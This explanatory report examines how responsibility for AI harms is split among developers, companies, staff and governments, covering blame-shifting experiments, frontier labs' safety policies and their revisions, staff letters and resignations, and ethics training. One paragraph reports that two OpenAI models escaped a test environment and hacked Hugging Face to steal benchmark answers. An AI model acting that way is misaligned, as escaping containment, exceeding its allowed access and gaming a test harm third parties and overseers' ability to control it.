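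*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can also shift blame to machines. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was a person for some and an algorithm for others. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room. The affected participant could then raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4.

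Even after a failure, participants on average gave the deciders a small reward. In the algorithm group, deciders who had relied on their own answers received €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. When the delegate was a person, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

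Their results only weakly support the contrast. Delegating to an algorithm saved people about 35 cents more than delegating to a person did, but the researchers did not report a test of that difference. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Participants also took little advantage of any extra saving, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be chance. People delegated mainly when they thought their own answers were poor, which is a good reason to delegate.

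Bartling and Fischbacher did find that people could shift blame to another person. The results most likely differ because Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates chose to be unfair, while Feier and colleagues' delegates only made mistakes. A regulator's failure to catch a dangerous product is usually closer to a mistake than to an unfair choice.

Neither experiment tests deference to a regulator. A participant who delegated gave up the decision, but a developer who leaves bias to the law still builds and sells the product. Participants also chose their delegate, who then definitely acted, whereas a developer doesn't appoint the regulator and may be relying on a law that hasn't been passed. Most importantly, participants who delegated had no way to prevent the harm, such as by paying for a second check. The experiments therefore measure how people assign blame afterwards, not whether developers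 take less care because they expect to escape blame.

A closer laboratory test would let participants pay to check a product that might cost someone else money. Researchers would tell some participants that an inspector will check the product later, tell others that an inspector might, and not mention an inspector to the rest. If the first two groups paid for fewer checks than the third, that would be evidence that people take less care when they expect a regulator to step in.

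### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would randomly assign participants, as the managers' experiment did, and measure their real work. Researchers could run it now with companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as CV-sorting software, for the European market. Respondents to Lai and colleagues' survey had very different ideas of when the Act would affect their projects, so researchers could change what many developers expect by giving them accurate information, without deceiving them.

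The treatment would be a briefing on bias in hiring software and how to test for it. All the briefings would be equally long, and the researchers would assign companies to three groups at random:

- The comparison group learns about the harm and the tests, with no mention of law.
- The second group also learns what the Act will require of software makers from December 2027.
- The third group learns what the Act will require of the employers who use the software.

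Before and after the briefing, the researchers would ask every company how likely it thinks the rules are to apply on time. Without those answers, a finding of no effect might only mean that the companies didn't believe the briefing.

The main outcome should be the safety of the product. Outside testers could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a gap in employment, before the briefing and six and twelve months after it. Project records would also show the hours spent on testing and the number of known faults repaired. Hours alone would be misleading, because a company can spend them on paperwork.

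If the second group did less than the comparison group, expecting regulation would have reduced its safety effort. The details would help to show why:

- If only the third group did less, its members were probably relying on their customers.
- If companies put off choosing a measure of bias but still repaired known faults, they were probably waiting for the final standards.
- If the companies that had already exceeded the requirements cut back most, they were probably settling for the legal minimum. The researchers would have to keep testing after December 2027 to see whether these companies recovered.

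The main obstacle is the number of companies the study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the change in the managers' concern for safety, about a quarter of a standard deviation, it would need roughly 250 companies in each group. Testing every product before the briefing could reduce this to about 130 per group if the early results predict the later ones well (a correlation of 0.7). Even then, nearly 400 companies in total would have to open their records and let outsiders test their software. Those that agree are likely to be more careful than those that refuse, so the study might miss the companies most inclined to leave safety to someone else.

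## How do frontier AI companies and their staff divide responsibility with governments?

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have published lists of the dangers they will guard against by themselves. They also say that no company can slow down alone and that governments have to make a slowdown possible. Many of their staff agree, but others have resigned because they think the companies are acting irresponsibly in the meantime.

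### What each company will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of safeguards that the company plans to maintain whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list for the whole industry. The first includes filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and a public Risk Report every three to six months. The second includes security strong enough to keep a government's hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this division.

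OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the critical tier. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it shut down the research prototype involved and paused some of its model development. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as critical for cyberattacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and has released both. The pledge allows release if OpenAI judges its own controls good enough. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released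 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, when it described some safeguards in its framework as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development without regulators.

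All three companies therefore accept a duty to test and protect their models, but make the most demanding duties depend on what their competitors do. While these American companies look to governments, the French company Mistral passes responsibility to its customers, like the engineers who left safety to the next firm in the supply chain. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices. It replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need.

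### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained what many people took to be a promise to stop if it could not make a model safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it to a standard called ASL-3. If a model still in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented" it.

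This explicit pause rule covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic had put in place by May 2025. Anthropic had left the standards for more dangerous models largely undefined, so its promise about those models depended on the general wording.

Anthropic had also said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would then add little to the total risk. It would publicly acknowledge the danger and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the original 2023 version had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

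The new version replaces the general promise with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of a large team of top researchers.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready (partly implied) | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
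| All close competitors can show strong safety | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor lacks comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must then press the US government to regulate | No promise to delay |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race with at least one careless competitor. The company had already allowed itself to continue in that situation, but as an exception it would have to invoke and explain, and it has now made continuing the normal course.

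### The reasons Anthropic gave

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards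 alone. The research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rules discouraged honesty, because Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed if doing so could trigger a costly pause. They were disappointed by the change at first, but came to think that admitting real constraints is better than retaining a promise the company would not honor. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

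The argument from competition depends on a prediction that a careful company does more good by continuing to compete than by stopping. Anthropic may be right, but it has a large financial interest in that conclusion. Its difficulty in testing whether a model is dangerous is a reason to doubt the thresholds, but also a reason for caution. Anthropic says it chose caution in such cases and applied the safeguards anyway.

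Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI have also denied that safety and capability inherently conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that they hope more powerful models will find ways to make later models safer. If they are right, stopping development could delay those safety improvements, but the companies would first have to build the models they find hard to control.

### The critics' case

Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have cost the company a lot, so it would have shown that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic could have made more promises that were fairly cheap and did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum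 staffing for its safety goals.

Another objection is the vicious cycle described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. The reservations that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made suggest that the cycle did not begin with Anthropic.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thinks that it has now dropped a "veneer of safety", and that its old promise was never a good measure of its responsibility.

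On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed it, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. Some signers want AI development to go faster and others want it to stop, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three other leaders among the signers of the Center's earlier statement on extinction risk.

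### Whether the duty moved to the state

In February, Anthropic gave up part of a duty that no government has taken on. Under its old policy, it had a forward-looking responsibility not to build a model that it could not make safe, subject to the exception in the footnote. It no longer accepts that responsibility in a close race. It recommends that third parties decide whether models are safe enough, but the recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the US federal government's de facto licensing of new models rests on unpublished rules. Anthropic therefore still makes most of the decision about whether its models are safe enough.

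This is deference to expected law, which Anthropic defends with a company's version of the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. The usual defences, that catastrophe is unlikely before the law arrives or that it could be reversed, fit poorly because Anthropic claims neither.

If only governments can solve the problem, Anthropic's remaining duty is to help them do it. Williams and Freund conclude that by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation. The old footnote required Anthropic to invest significantly in lobbying if it used the exception, whereas the company now only "aspires" to advance the industry-wide measures through policy advocacy and other means. But it has also set a public goal of proposing rules that become stricter as the risk grows. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in June 2026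 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

A company's lobbying may differ from its public requests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Both the accusation and OpenAI's statement could be true. A company may want governments to be able to slow everyone down in an emergency and still resist outside audits now.

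### How governments have answered

The US government has mostly declined the role the companies want it to take. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. Anthropic reasons the same way about rival companies.

State legislators have been more willing to regulate. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws call recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot" and describe protecting the public as an increasingly urgent question. But no state can bind developers in another country. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a pause and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Congress has not passed his proposal.

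On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement between countries called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

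A company would need disclosure and independent checks to trust that its competitors had slowed down too. However, the compact is still a proposal, and principles would not bind companies until countries wrote them into law. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. So Anthropic is waiting for governments, the US government says it can't move without China, and Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own law. Each has a reasonable argument for wanting a wider agreement first, but together their positions leave the decision with the companies for now.

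### What staff have asked for

Employees have sometimes wanted their company to restrain the government, and sometimes the reverse. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and to promise never to build technology for warfare. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote. Google let the contract lapse and ruled out work on weapons, but it dropped that restriction in 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also moved away from earlier bans on military work.

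The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. Its 13 signers were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six of them were anonymous. They asked for anonymous ways to report risks and for protection against retaliation. These measures would let employees do part of the regulator's work, at least until regulation improved.

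In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI again asked their companies to resist the Pentagon, this time over its demands for fewer limits on military AI. In a letter, they urged the two companies to "stand together" so that the government could not play them off against each other (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The staff did not want to leave ethical decisions to the government, which was the customer in this case.

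In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

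### Staying, speaking out or leaving

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He did not accept that responsibility lay mainly with governments, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards and an OpenAI robotics lead who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contracts had left earlier in 2026.

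Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But he also wrote that the company "is trying its best", and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that he considers current models low-risk. These two beliefs would make staying reasonable, because a researcher who thinks the employer is sincere and the worst danger lies ahead can hope to find a solution in time.

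On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Earlier that year, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had said that it was up to policymakers to act. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think that governments should solve a problem and that employees should stop adding to it.

The best argument for staying at a frontier AI company is that insiders can see and change things that outsiders can't. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to staff with ordinary clearance and to let them report breaches of its policy anonymously, and an employee who resigns loses both. If the most cautious people leave, those who remain to review a risky release may also be less likely to object. But this argument can justify staying indefinitely, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name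 something they have changed and something that would make them leave.

Employees who speak out while staying at a company keep their access and inform the public. They also take some risk. The Bay Area train engineers lost their jobs after speaking out. Anthropic says it will not use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, though legal protection for whistleblowers matters more when a company breaks its word. A company can also tolerate a critic and change nothing, and readers may even take the critic's presence as a sign that the company is listening.

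An employee who leaves withdraws their labour and makes their warning easier to believe, since people rarely give up a good job for effect. One easily replaced engineer will hardly slow a company by leaving, but many leaving together might, which is a reason for Bengio to address staff as a group. The case for leaving also depends on the employee's work. Someone who makes models more powerful stops adding to the danger by leaving, while someone like Hubinger may stop helping to solve it.

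### What letters and resignations show about most staff

The signatures on a letter give only a minimum count of its supporters. When Axios counted the signatures on the military letter in February, more than 40 came from OpenAI, which had an estimated workforce of fewer than 10,000. Support there could have been anywhere from about 0.4%, if nobody else agreed, to 100%, if everybody did. More than 160 signatures came from Google, whose parent company has nearly 200,000 employees, but most of them don't build frontier models, so a percentage of that workforce is even less informative. The letter later gathered almost a thousand signatures from the two companies, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but the possible range of support is still very wide.

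*Pacing the Frontier* has more signers but is weaker evidence of independent opinion. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Both companies then endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees risked little by agreeing with their bosses. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The mild wording also attracted people who disagree about whether to slow down, much as milder wording won more agreement in the survey of nanoscientists.

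Coxon left when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that the thousands who stayed agree with him. They may disagree, or they may agree but have shares, a mortgage or a safety project that they don't want to abandon. Coxon was describing his colleagues when he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, and two current employees publicly backed him. These statements make it likely that some researchers have this fear, but not that most share it or would want the same laws.

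*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Ninety-eight percent agreed that leading AI companies should have third parties audit their models. But the researchers had chosen leading experts, many from outside the companies, and asked what companies should do, not whether governments should require it. Learning what most frontier staff think about government requirements would take an anonymous survey of a random sample at each company.

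## Does ethics training change what practitioners take on?

Ethics training seems to make computing students more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical problems. There is much less evidence that it makes them accept more responsibility, and very little about what they later do at work. Studies often fail to distinguish between noticing an ethical problem, accepting it as one's own, knowing what to do about it, and doing it.

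An engineer building a CV-sorting tool could fall short in any of four ways. She may not notice that the tool marks down applicants with employment gaps, or she may notice but think the employer should deal with it. She may accept the problem as hers but not know how to test for it, or know how but skip the test to meet a release deadline. A course that helps with one of these failures may not help with the others.

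### Noticing a problem

Psychologists call the ability to recognise ethical issues and attach importance to them "ethical sensitivity". Battistuzzi and colleagues used a story about rescue drones to assess it in 21 robotics doctoral students, as preparation for a training module they were developing. Nearly all the students noticed risks to safety and privacy, but they were less alert to whether the engineer in the story was reliable. Five students read a scene in which the engineer has forgotten the spare generators and thinks of borrowing one from the firefighters, and only two of them saw an ethical problem.

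The article also lists which students had studied ethics before, allowing a rough comparison. Two of the four with some ethics training noticed that the drones' private funder might be a problem, compared with two of the other 17. Chance alone would produce a result this favourable to training about one time in seven, and students who take an ethics course may already be more alert to such problems.

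The University of Toronto teaches ethics in short modules inside ordinary computing courses, an approach known as embedded ethics. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises a 2024 study of Toronto students on industrial and research placements. The study examined whether the modules had made students better at recognising ethical issues on these placements, and whether students thought the modules had helped them handle those issues. It concluded that modules can have these benefits but that the questions needed further assessment. Diane Horton, who leads the assessments, was more confident in the university's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations*, saying "we have evidence" that students are better able to identify ethical issues in their work. Students' own reports are weak evidence of this, because a course may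 teach them to call more things ethical issues without helping them spot a flaw they would have missed.

Practitioners also notice different problems depending on what they count as harm. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velázquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, found that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others worried about bias and people relying too much on AI. She suspects that checklists and impact assessments work less well than their designers hope because they assume that everyone understands harm in the same way. Her paper proposes a survey and interviews on how personal experience, employers and the media shape these assumptions, and has no results yet. If she is right, two engineers could complete the same training and checklist and still look for different harms.

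### Accepting it as one's own

A teaching module at the University of Texas at Austin directly addressed who is responsible for preventing harm. In *Responsible Robotics*, Vekhter and Biswas (2023) describe spending a week of two robotics courses on MediBots, an invented company that delivers medicines by self-driving vehicle and drone. Students played managers, developers, operators or users. They worked out, for example, what would happen if the engineers halved the price of the drones, or if managers secretly shared customers' data with advertisers. On the last day they discussed whether companies, markets or governments should make sure such services reach everyone fairly.

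Afterwards, 33 graduate students and 28 undergraduates answered an anonymous survey. Nearly all of them thought that considering the social effects of robots was part of a roboticist's job. The statements they judged included one that these effects are "a job for others".

The survey can't show that the module changed anyone's mind because, as Vekhter and Biswas acknowledge, they did not ask for the students' views beforehand. Many students may have already held the same opinion. Even most of the German secondary-school pupils in *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026) thought that politicians, companies and developers must share responsibility for AI ethics and data privacy. One pupil wrote of developers that "those who create the mess must also clean it up". The robotics students had also just spent a week with teachers who plainly hoped they would care about these issues. And they could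 agree that social effects are part of the job without saying how large a part, whereas the questionnaire for European roboticists at least let respondents choose between shared and mainly personal responsibility.

Asking the students beforehand would not have shown how much responsibility they leave to others, because a student can believe that social effects are part of her job and still expect her employer or a future law to deal with most of them. A more direct test would describe one harm, such as how the CV tool treats employment gaps, and ask trained and untrained engineers to divide the duty to prevent it among the engineer, the employer, the customer and the regulator.

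The best answer in such a test would not always be the one that assigns the engineer the most responsibility. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a course should not teach them that they do. Good training would lead engineers to take on the checks that only they can make, and to notice when they are relying on a rule that doesn't exist.

### Knowing what to do

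The largest of the Toronto evaluations measured students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in identifying, raising and discussing them. In early 2021, students in one introductory course took two modules on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Each student argued for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or someone who put privacy first. Students in another introductory course took no modules. *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, an outside summary of the study, gives the average scores out of 42.

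| Group | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the modules | 217 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| No modules | 624 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The modules were associated with an extra gain of about 3.9 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a substantial gain for so little teaching. The students were not randomly assigned, and the two groups differed in other ways (24% of those who took the modules were women, compared with 38% of the others). But their starting scores were almost the same, so the modules probably caused much of the gain. A follow-up study in 2023 found that more modules were not necessarily better. A modest number spread over a degree might be enough to keep students interested and confident.

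A student who feels ready to raise an ethical issue, however, may still not know how to test a model for bias or whom to tell about the result. The score also combines interest with confidence, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. Evaluations of other courses have similar limits. Harvard's *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80% of students in every course of a pilot programme found the ethics sessions interesting. *Practising responsibility* (2025) uses students' coursework and comments to judge a course in Groningen, Pavia and Turin that aimed to increase their sense of responsibility. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) examined students' confidence about ethics topics and whether they thought the topics belonged in the curriculum. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern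 University's modules, but warns that this kind of teaching has become popular faster than evidence of its benefits has appeared.

Working practitioners often have to teach themselves about AI's harms. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 educators who had developed training for them, across 16 organisations. Most had learned on the job by searching for material, following experts on social media and talking to colleagues. One product manager first came across the subject on Instagram, where artists were protesting that the portrait app Lensa used a model trained on their work without their consent.

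The formal training practitioners did receive tended to be computational. For instance, they learned to compare a model's performance across demographic groups, or to get a model to produce harmful answers. One educator asked learners to reproduce a published method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The educator worried learners would conclude that "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra", but thought they probably wouldn't care about the problem at all without the exercise.

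Other training taught procedure, such as how to fill in a model card or pass the company's internal review. One educator compared this to a daily team meeting where people check whether they followed the process rather than whether it achieved anything. Another described employees who knew their company had AI principles but could not name one, like the Australian practitioner who had forgotten what the company's motto stood for.

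Both kinds of training are useful. An engineer who can compare error rates between groups may catch a bias in a hiring tool that a well-meaning colleague would miss. But neither kind prepares her to tell a manager that the product should not go ahead, and several practitioners wanted help with that sort of conversation. Madaio and colleagues also worry that treating fairness as a technical problem suggests to engineers that deeper reflection is somebody else's job. If so, training could teach people to run a test while making them less inclined to ask who might be hurt.

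Employers' priorities partly explain why the training took this form. Educators thought people learned best in small groups with a live instructor, especially about social questions that have no single right answer. But companies wanted courses that could reach large numbers of employees quickly, so educators made self-study materials, five-minute videos and exercises that took less than an hour. Some educators lost their teams to reorganisations or layoffs. Many learners were also in a hurry, and one educator described their attitude to the company's review as "just tell me what the thing is so that I can do it".

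These interviews describe training but don't measure its effects, and the educators often had only testimonials as evidence. All 16 practitioners already had some experience of responsible AI work, so people who have never thought about it may learn even less. The need for training has probably grown since the interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* cites growing evidence that generative AI has widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge.

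### Doing it

The most informative experiment on decisions tested a code of ethics rather than a course. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had a code since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it serves that purpose, using 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

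All the participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Each participant then read 11 short scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

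The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the material didn't change the result.

This finding is uncertain, as the results from a scenario modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal show. Volkswagen's software had made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 43% were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 38% of those who didn't see it. With about 50 people in each group, seeing the code could have lowered willingness by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. Reliably detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 350 developers in each group. In another scenario, only 12 of the 168 participants would have copied confidential work onto a personal drive, so the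 code had little room to improve their answers.

The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment shows only what the code adds to a general reminder. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the result as evidence that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. That conclusion is too strong for one small experiment, particularly since several earlier experiments in other fields found that codes did reduce unethical decisions, while others found no effect. The result suggests only that a brief look at this code is unlikely to change decisions dramatically. The code may be too vague, since such codes often lack guidance that people can act on, according to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025).

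McNamara and colleagues found a stronger link between students' decisions and their knowledge of the news. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story in the scenario would have written the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that training could connect developers' decisions with well-known scandals. The idea is promising, but the study didn't randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Students who recognised the story may also have realised which answer the researchers would think was right.

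Accepting responsibility may matter more than knowing the rules. McNamara and colleagues cite 1996 research by Susan Harrington, who found that codes of ethics did little to stop information-systems employees from misusing computers, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. The comparison is loose because Harrington studied computer misuse rather than the design of products that might hurt strangers. Still, her findings are a reason for evaluators to measure acceptance of responsibility separately instead of assuming that it comes with knowledge.

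McNamara and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. They had first interviewed a few software engineering researchers, who were reluctant to discuss ethical dilemmas they had faced themselves. The Toronto team's one example of action is a student who had taken its modules and organised an event on electronic waste during an internship. One case can't show that the modules caused this, or that trained engineers build safer products. Evidence on practical tools has the same gap. A review cited by De Miguel Velázquez found that researchers usually evaluate responsible AI tools for ease of use, not for whether they achieve their purpose.

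### Training people who have little power

Critics could object that training puts the burden on the wrong people. Madaio and colleagues draw on research into corporate "safety cultures", in which researchers warn against relying on workers to change a company that discourages them from raising concerns. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students look for jobs, cites earlier findings that engineers' concerns were typically about how people would use a technology, which engineers had limited influence over, and less often about its design.

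Training can even leave such an engineer worse off. Before the course, she could honestly say she didn't know the CV tool might screen out people who had been ill. Afterwards she can't, so she is easier to blame, but she has no more time to test the tool and no more authority to delay it. Her employer can also point to the course as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

This is a good argument against offering training instead of time and authority, but a weak one against training itself. Engineers control some things, such as how readily a tool approves insurance claims or what a robot shows its operators, and they need to recognise what they are deciding. An engineer who can't fix a problem may still be able to describe it accurately to someone who can, which also takes skill.

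Courses can also teach people how to act when they have little power on their own. The Texas students discussed reporting a concern to more senior people, finding colleagues who share it, asking for an independent ombudsperson and choosing employers that welcome objections. Madaio and colleagues recommend that companies support mentoring and groups where practitioners can learn from one another. An engineer's concerns are harder to ignore when colleagues support them, but a company-run group may avoid the concerns that most threaten the company's profits.

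Companies could also train managers and founders. Some of the practitioners Madaio and colleagues interviewed were informally teaching their own bosses, and one had to explain to a company's founders why a model's output was racist. A manager who understands the harm can move a deadline or turn down a customer, so training her may prevent more harm than spending the same time training an engineer who reports to her, though none of these studies compared the two.

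## Which incentives and organizational structures change who takes responsibility?

An engineer who has learned to spot bias in a hiring tool still needs time to test for it and a way to get it fixed. Companies and legislators have tried to provide these by hiring specialists, changing what they reward, requiring documentation and protecting employees who object. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from asking the people involved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing products.

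### Dedicated responsible AI staff

Responsible AI staff are meant to make finding and reducing the harms of their company's systems a specific person's job, rather than a duty that everyone vaguely shares. A team with doubts about its CV-sorting tool, for example, then knows whom to ask, and that person has time to answer.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One recalled running into the question "Whose job is this?" when raising fairness with colleagues. The interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and the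 company formed a full-time team only afterwards.

When asked to describe an ideal future, most interviewees imagined a required review before the release of any new feature. One suggested a separate role for checking systems already in use, which would leave engineers free to experiment. A few already worked with internal review boards or had colleagues who covered several product groups.

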